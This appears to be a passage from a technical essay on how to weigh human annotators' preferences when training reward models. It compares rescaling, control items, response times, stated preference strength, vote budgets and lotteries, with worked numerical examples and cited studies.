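Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a theory's scores unscaled if it rates all options equally, since rescaling them would mean dividing by zero. This solves the problem for an annotator we know is indifferent, but an estimated reward almost never has a spread of exactly zero.

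Shrinking the clicker's estimated spread towards the typical annotator's before dividing reduces the clicker's vote. If the typical spread is 2 and the weight ω on the clicker's own estimate is 0.2, the divisor rises from 0.4 to 1.45, and the clicker's vote falls from 1 to 0.28. The developer has to adjust the divisor and leave the reward unchanged. If they halve the clicker's reward and then divide it by its new spread, the changes cancel and the clicker gets a full vote again. Pulling the clicker's reward towards the group's average reward doesn't help either, because dividing then gives the clicker a full vote for whatever the group already prefers.

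A developer can also multiply each rescaled reward by its reliability, the share of its measured variance that sampling error doesn't explain. With 25 comparisons each, this factor is about 0.90 for annotator 1 and 0.82 for annotators 2 and 3. For a random clicker, it averages roughly zero over many pairs. With more labels, the factors for the three real annotators approach 1, whereas under plain summing annotator 1's advantage would stay at 2.7 however much data the developer collected.

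*PEBS* predicted PRISM participants' scores with and without shrinkage. Adjusting everyone with one shared line left a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line to each person's scores reduced it to 23.7, and shrinking those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3. The average gain from shrinkage was small, but it improved the predictions for 77% of participants. Uncertain fits are likely to be a bigger problem with pairwise choices, which contain less information than ratings.

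Freedman has the reward models vote instead of rescaling their rewards, using a rule whose outcome doesn't change when someone adds a near-copy of a candidate. But a careless annotator's ranking still counts as much as anyone else's, and rankings don't show when an annotator finds a compromise almost as good as their favourite.

### Strong preferences and the choice of reference set

Rescaling also reduces the influence of annotators who really do care more. Suppose three annotators are equally consistent. One is blind and prefers response A by 3 because it works with a screen reader. The other two prefer the look of response B, by 0.5 each. A is better by 2 in total, but rescaling gives B two votes to one on this pair. Aouad and colleagues object that standard pooled training gives strong preferences too little influence. Their objection applies even more strongly to full rescaling, which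 ignores the overall size of a person's preferences.

A broad reference set partly answers this objection. If the blind annotator is indifferent about most other prompts, the spread of their rewards over the whole set is small, and dividing by it enlarges the few preferences they do have. The blind annotator could then outweigh both of the others on screen-reader formatting. But an annotator who feels strongly about everything gains nothing from a broad set, because dividing by their large spread shrinks all of their preferences.

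The outcome also depends on which responses the developer includes. In the worked example, C wins with a rescaled sum of 2. Suppose the developer adds a response D that annotator 1 likes exactly as much as C, and that annotators 2 and 3 detest, with a fitted reward of −4. The range for annotators 2 and 3 grows from 2 to 6, so their rescaled preference for C over A shrinks to a third of its former size. The new totals are 2.33 for A, 2.1 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D. A now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and D is worst or tied for worst for every annotator.

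This could harm people. If a developer fills the reference set with abusive responses aimed at one group, annotators from that group will probably have very large reward gaps there. Dividing their rewards by the spread on that set then reduces their influence on every other subject.

Repeated responses can also change which response wins, unless the developer divides by the range. Suppose the two annotators value four responses at 1, 0, 0, 0 and at 0, 1, 1, 0. With the standard deviation as divisor, the first response wins by 2.31 to 2.00. If the reference set also contains two slightly reworded copies of the first response, the scores become 2.00 and 2.12, and the first response loses. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls the condition that such copies make no difference "cloning indifference".

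No choice of divisor avoids the dependence on other responses. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the same problem for moral theories, any normalization that respects unanimous preferences either depends on irrelevant alternatives or makes one party a dictator. The abstract of *Relative Utilitarianism* opens with a quoted argument that this is unavoidable if we compare people by their preferences alone. To tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does, we have to see how each compares x and y with other things.

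The developer can at least choose the set of prompts and responses sensibly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting options by how likely the decision-maker was, before learning anything, to face them, and keeping those weights fixed afterwards. For a language model, this could mean sampling prompts from expected use and responses from the base model, removing near-copies, and fixing the set before looking at any annotator's rewards. If the developer instead kept resampling responses from the model during training, the annotators' relative influence would change as the model did. Responses the model is very unlikely to write, like D, would then rarely enter the set.

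### Equal say as fairness

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons to normalize, and only the first requires people's stakes to actually be equal. First, one could claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally good and bad. Second, one could accept that stakes differ but think it unfair for a person with extremely strong preferences (a "utility monster") to decide everything. Third, someone who thinks there is no fact about how different people's utilities compare might still want an equitable rule for settling disagreements.

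The fairness argument for equal influence works better for annotators than for moral theories. Critics object that theories have no claim to fair treatment, so a theory that treats a decision as unimportant should be represented that way. Annotators are people, or stand in for users who are, and they can reasonably complain about getting less influence because they were tired or because the reward model's features predict them poorly. But the blind annotator can also complain about getting only an equal say on a page's formatting, since they can't read the page without the right formatting and so have more at stake. Fairness therefore supports equal influence most strongly when the developer has no good evidence about who has more at stake.

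Rescaling also gives annotators less reason to exaggerate. Under plain summing, annotators gain influence by always choosing the same way. With rescaling, they gain nothing by exaggerating all their preferences by the same factor. They can still gain by exaggerating selectively, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no non-dictatorial normalization of this kind is immune to lying. Suppose one annotator values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and another values them at 0.3, 1 and 0. If both choose honestly, B wins by 1.6 to 1.3. If the first annotator instead always picks A over B and picks B over C half the time, their rescaled values become 1, 0 and 0, and A wins by 1.3 to 1.

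## Information that can tell noise from strength of feeling

Rescaling is unfair to annotators who have more at stake, but collecting more choices doesn't help a developer identify them. If annotator 1 compares A with B 100 times, the standard error of their fitted gap of 2.94 is about 0.46. After 10,000 comparisons, it is about 0.05. The fitted gap is the product of b and the utility gap, so measuring it more precisely doesn't separate the two.

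Other kinds of information can separate noise from strength of feeling, but each works only if the developer assumes that something is the same for different people.

### Control items

A control item is a comparison whose utility gap the developer can treat as equal for everyone, such as a response with a correct sum against one with an incorrect sum. If that shared gap is g, annotator i's fitted gap is b_i g on the controls and b_i Δu_i on a question of values. Dividing the second by the first cancels b_i and leaves Δu_i / g.

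| Choice rate on controls | Choice rate on the value question | Fitted gap on controls | Fitted gap on the value question | Value gap divided by control gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 75% | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 95% | 1.10 | 2.94 | 2.7 |

The annotator in the third row is careful but has only a weak preference, which the correction preserves. Rescaling by spread on this one pair would have raised that preference to 1.

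Controls can change the outcome of the running example. Suppose annotator 1 gets 95% of the controls right. If annotators 2 and 3 do too, their 75% choice rates reflect weak preferences, and A leads by 1 − 0.37 − 0.37, or about 0.25. If they get only 75% right, they are noisier but care as much as annotator 1, and B leads by 1.

The controls have to be hard enough that people sometimes get them wrong, because an annotator with a perfect score has no finite control gap to divide by. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 controls. Even with 100 controls, the standard error of the estimated control gap is about 16% of the gap for an annotator who is right 95% of the time and 21% for one who is right 75% of the time.

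A more serious problem is that an annotator's noise on factual questions may not match their noise on questions of value. Mistakes in arithmetic partly reflect skill at arithmetic. An annotator with clear tastes who is bad at arithmetic would be placed in the fourth row and get 2.7 times the weight of someone in the first row. An annotator who is good at arithmetic but reads long texts carelessly would be placed in the third row, and the developer would mistake their careless reading for indifference.

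Ghosal and colleagues tested control tasks that were more like the real task. They told people which reward to pursue, estimated b from how well their feedback matched it, and used that b when inferring a different reward. Seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards in a grid navigation task. Using a fitted b instead of b = 1 improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the steering was slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

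In the simulations, b for short-sighted people carried over well from one reward to another, but b for people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes carried over poorly. The simulations did not compare questions of fact with questions of taste.

A developer could borrow their method by asking annotators which response a reader who wanted only brevity would prefer. Answering this takes as much reading as answering the real question. But it wouldn't capture the hesitation of someone torn between two things they want, because the instructions specify what matters.

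Ghosal and colleagues also advise guessing b too low rather than too high, because a learner that overestimates a person's consistency relies too much on their mistaken choices. This is sensible when learning one person's reward, but when each person's reward is divided by their b and then summed, guessing b too low gives that person too much weight.

Annotators can exploit this correction. If annotator 1 deliberately gets a quarter of the controls wrong, their corrected preference for A rises from 1.0 to 2.7. Paying annotators for correct answers would discourage this, but they might then concentrate harder on the controls than on the value questions, in which case their b would differ between the two.

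### Response times and caution

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take is also evidence of how strong the preference is. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a choice as a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally starts at zero and moves at an average rate v, called the drift, with random fluctuations along the way. The person picks A when the tally reaches a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high a and waits for more evidence.

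Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use three consequences of this model. Counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1,

P(A over B) = σ(2av)

mean signed choice = tanh(av)

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a fitted reward gap of 2av, so from choices alone we can learn only the product of caution (a) and drift (v). Dividing the second line by the third gives their ratio, v/a. With the product and the ratio, we can solve for v and a separately.

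| Annotator | Mean decision time | Fitted reward gap | Caution a | Drift v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A 95% of the time, quickly | 4 seconds | 2.94 | 2.56 | 0.58 |
| Picks A 95% of the time, slowly | 16 seconds | 2.94 | 5.12 | 0.29 |
| Picks B 75% of the time | 4 seconds | 1.10 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

If annotator 1 is the quick one and the other two also take 4 seconds, A leads by about 0.05 in summed drift. If annotator 1 is the slow one, much of their consistency comes from caution, and B leads by 0.24.

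Li and colleagues assume that the drift equals the utility difference. The model measures drift relative to the size of a person's random fluctuations, which it fixes at 1 for everybody. If someone's tally fluctuates twice as much, their measured drift and measured caution are both halved, and their choices and response times are exactly the same as those of a person who really has those lower values. Response times can therefore correct for noise that comes from hurrying, but not for noise that comes from finding the responses confusing, because confusion and weak feeling both lower the measured drift.

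Economists have looked for results that don't depend on this model. Even one person's choice rates can mislead if the noise is lopsided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Their appetite for risk varies, and they take the gamble 40% of the time. A model with symmetric noise, such as Bradley–Terry, would assign the certain payment a higher utility. But the gamble's average utility is slightly higher, because this person sometimes likes it a great deal.

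Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show how response times can help avoid this mistake. They assume that a person decides faster when the difference they feel at that moment is larger. If A has been chosen at least as often as B by every cut-off time, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. In the gambling example, the fastest choices all favour the gamble while the overall count favours the certain payment, so the rule doesn't show which has the higher average utility. The rule compares two options for one person, and doesn't show whether annotator 1 cares more than annotator 2.

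*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) explains that choices and response times together determine only a combination of how strongly people feel and how feeling translates into speed. If that translation is known, we can recover the whole distribution of feelings. If it may differ from person to person, a fast annotator might feel strongly or just be quick, which makes strength of feeling harder to compare between annotators.

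In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use a control question to adjust for how quickly each person tends to answer. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, they divided each person's response times by the time that person took to state their marital status. They also asked people to refine their first answers. Among people who gave the same first answer, such as "rather happy," those who then chose "very happy" had answered the first question faster, on average, than those who chose "moderately happy." The same pattern appeared in all 28 comparisons, 25 of which were significant at the 1% level.

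So speed reflects strength of feeling across people, at least on average and by their own report. But stating one's marital status takes little thought or reading, whereas judging two chatbot responses can take a minute of reading. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 both need 4 seconds to decide, but annotator 1 reads for 40 seconds first and annotator 2 for 80. At a given choice rate, the estimated drift is proportional to one over the square root of the recorded time. A developer who forgot to subtract reading time would therefore give annotator 2 about 28% less weight than an equally decided annotator 1, because annotator 2 reads more slowly.

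Annotators could also gain weight by clicking sooner. Answering four times as fast at the same choice rate doubles the estimated drift.

### Experiments with choices and times

Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times. They then simulated 300 repetitions of a time-limited search for that person's favourite option. In all three datasets, searches that used both choices and response times found the favourite more often than searches that used choices alone. Response times help most when preferences are strong, because near-certain choices carry little information.

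Their method estimates v/a, which is enough to rank one person's options but is a poor quantity to sum across people. If two annotators have the same drift and their cautions are 1 and 2, summing Bradley–Terry rewards gives the more cautious one twice the influence, while summing v/a gives the less cautious one twice the influence. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the use of response times to neural reward models, where developers can't ask about the same pair many times.

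Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) estimate the group average directly in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Their method turns each choice and its response time into an unbiased estimate of that person's drift, then averages the estimates. They prove that the result converges to the average drift even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. This would avoid the limit on average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved for choices alone.

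The proof requires everyone to be equally cautious, which Echenique and colleagues describe as "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley–Terry." This excludes the differences in b that make summing a problem. If caution varies, their estimate of the shared value converges to that of the least cautious person. They suggest estimating caution separately for groups a developer can identify, such as people using different annotation interfaces. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times to adapt to new people's rewards, and fixes the boundary at ½ for everyone.

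Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Using 5,000 anonymous choices and their response times, they recovered the direction of the average preference to within about 4 degrees, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for a pooled Bradley–Terry fit. But they measured this error against an average of separately fitted Bradley–Terry rewards, as in the test of the sign estimator, so the result can't show whether response times correct the disputed weighting.

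### Stated strength

A developer can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, which can separate noise from strength of feeling if they judge some pairs twice. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 each mark 50 pairs "slightly better" and judge them again a week later. If "slightly" means the same utility gap for both, any difference in their consistency on these pairs comes from noise. If their answers imply that annotator 1 chooses the preferred response 95% of the time and annotator 2 does so 75% of the time, annotator 1 is 2.7 times as consistent, measured in log-odds.

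This method's weakness is that annotators may not mean the same thing by "slightly better". People who tend to understate their preferences would look too consistent on the pairs they label this way, and would lose weight after the correction. Annotators can also mark every preference as strong. A developer could limit the number of strong labels, but then everyone would be recorded as having the same number of strong preferences, whether they do or not.

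*ResponseRank* tested response times and stated strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains one shared reward model to put a larger difference in reward between the two responses when the preference is stronger. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and writing justifications. Stated strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

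The method compares strengths only within each annotator's own answers, so differences between annotators in speed or word use don't distort the comparison. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't show which annotators care more than others.

Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was the most useful signal in that experiment, raising accuracy by 3.0 points. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates agreement by having a language model judge each pair ten times, then trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores where the ten judgements agree. For 150 test pairs, three people estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

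Agreement measures how many people share a preference, which can be very different from how strongly any of them hold it. If all ten judges slightly prefer A, the pair gets the full margin of 1. If six strongly prefer A and four slightly prefer B, it gets 0.2. These margins may help a developer predict what most users would choose, but they don't measure how much the choice matters to any one annotator.

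### Vote budgets

Annotators can claim a strong preference without giving anything up, so a developer might make them use part of a limited budget to express one. In quadratic voting, each person gets the same number of credits, and casting k votes on a question uses k² credits. If a vote is equally likely to matter on every question, people do best by casting votes in proportion to how much they care. With 100 credits and two questions, someone who cares three times as much about the first casts about 9.5 votes on it and 3.2 on the second.

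Someone who cares ten times as much about both questions casts the same votes. The budget fixes the sum of each person's squared votes, so using it means assuming much the same thing as when dividing rewards by their standard deviation, that everybody has the same total at stake. But with a budget, people choose where their influence goes instead of having it depend on their consistency. The blind annotator who needs a page to work with a screen reader could spend all 100 credits on that question and cast 10 votes. Two sighted annotators who spread their credits evenly over 25 questions would cast 2 votes each on it.

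Exaggerating on one question now leaves an annotator with less say on the others. But annotators can still gain by spending fewer credits on questions they expect to win anyway, and a person who allocates votes carelessly spends a full budget, just as a random clicker gets a full vote after rescaling.

Letting annotators buy credits with their own money would show who has more at stake overall, if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. It would also give richer annotators more say.

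### Choices over lotteries

Gambles are the standard way for economists to measure how large one utility difference is compared with another. Suppose an annotator likes A best, then B, then C. The developer offers either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The annotator is indifferent at

p* = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

If p* is 0.8, B's utility is four-fifths of the way from C's to A's. The consistency parameter doesn't appear in the formula. A noisy annotator switches from B to the gamble more gradually as p rises, but with symmetric noise they still choose each half the time at p*. Ordinary comparisons can give the same ratio if b is the same for every pair. The lottery method also works when an annotator pays more attention to some pairs than others, and it measures utility in the sense that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

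Lopsided noise can still move the switching point. In the example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the person takes the gamble half the time when the chance of winning 20 is 6.7%, but the gamble's average utility equals that of the certain payment when the chance is 4.8%. Annotators may also struggle to imagine a 30% chance of a badly written email.

Lotteries over responses place each person's utilities on a scale from their own worst response to their own best. To compare annotators, the developer has to add an outcome that is worth the same to all of them, and money is the obvious candidate. Suppose annotator 1 prefers A but would accept B for $2, while annotators 2 and 3 prefer B but would each accept A for $1.50. Adding the dollar amounts favours B by $3 to $2. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to annotator 1 as to the others, A is better by 4 to 3.

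Real payments give people a reason to answer honestly when each choice decides only what the person making it receives. If the answers also decide how a shared model behaves, annotator 1 can ask for $20.
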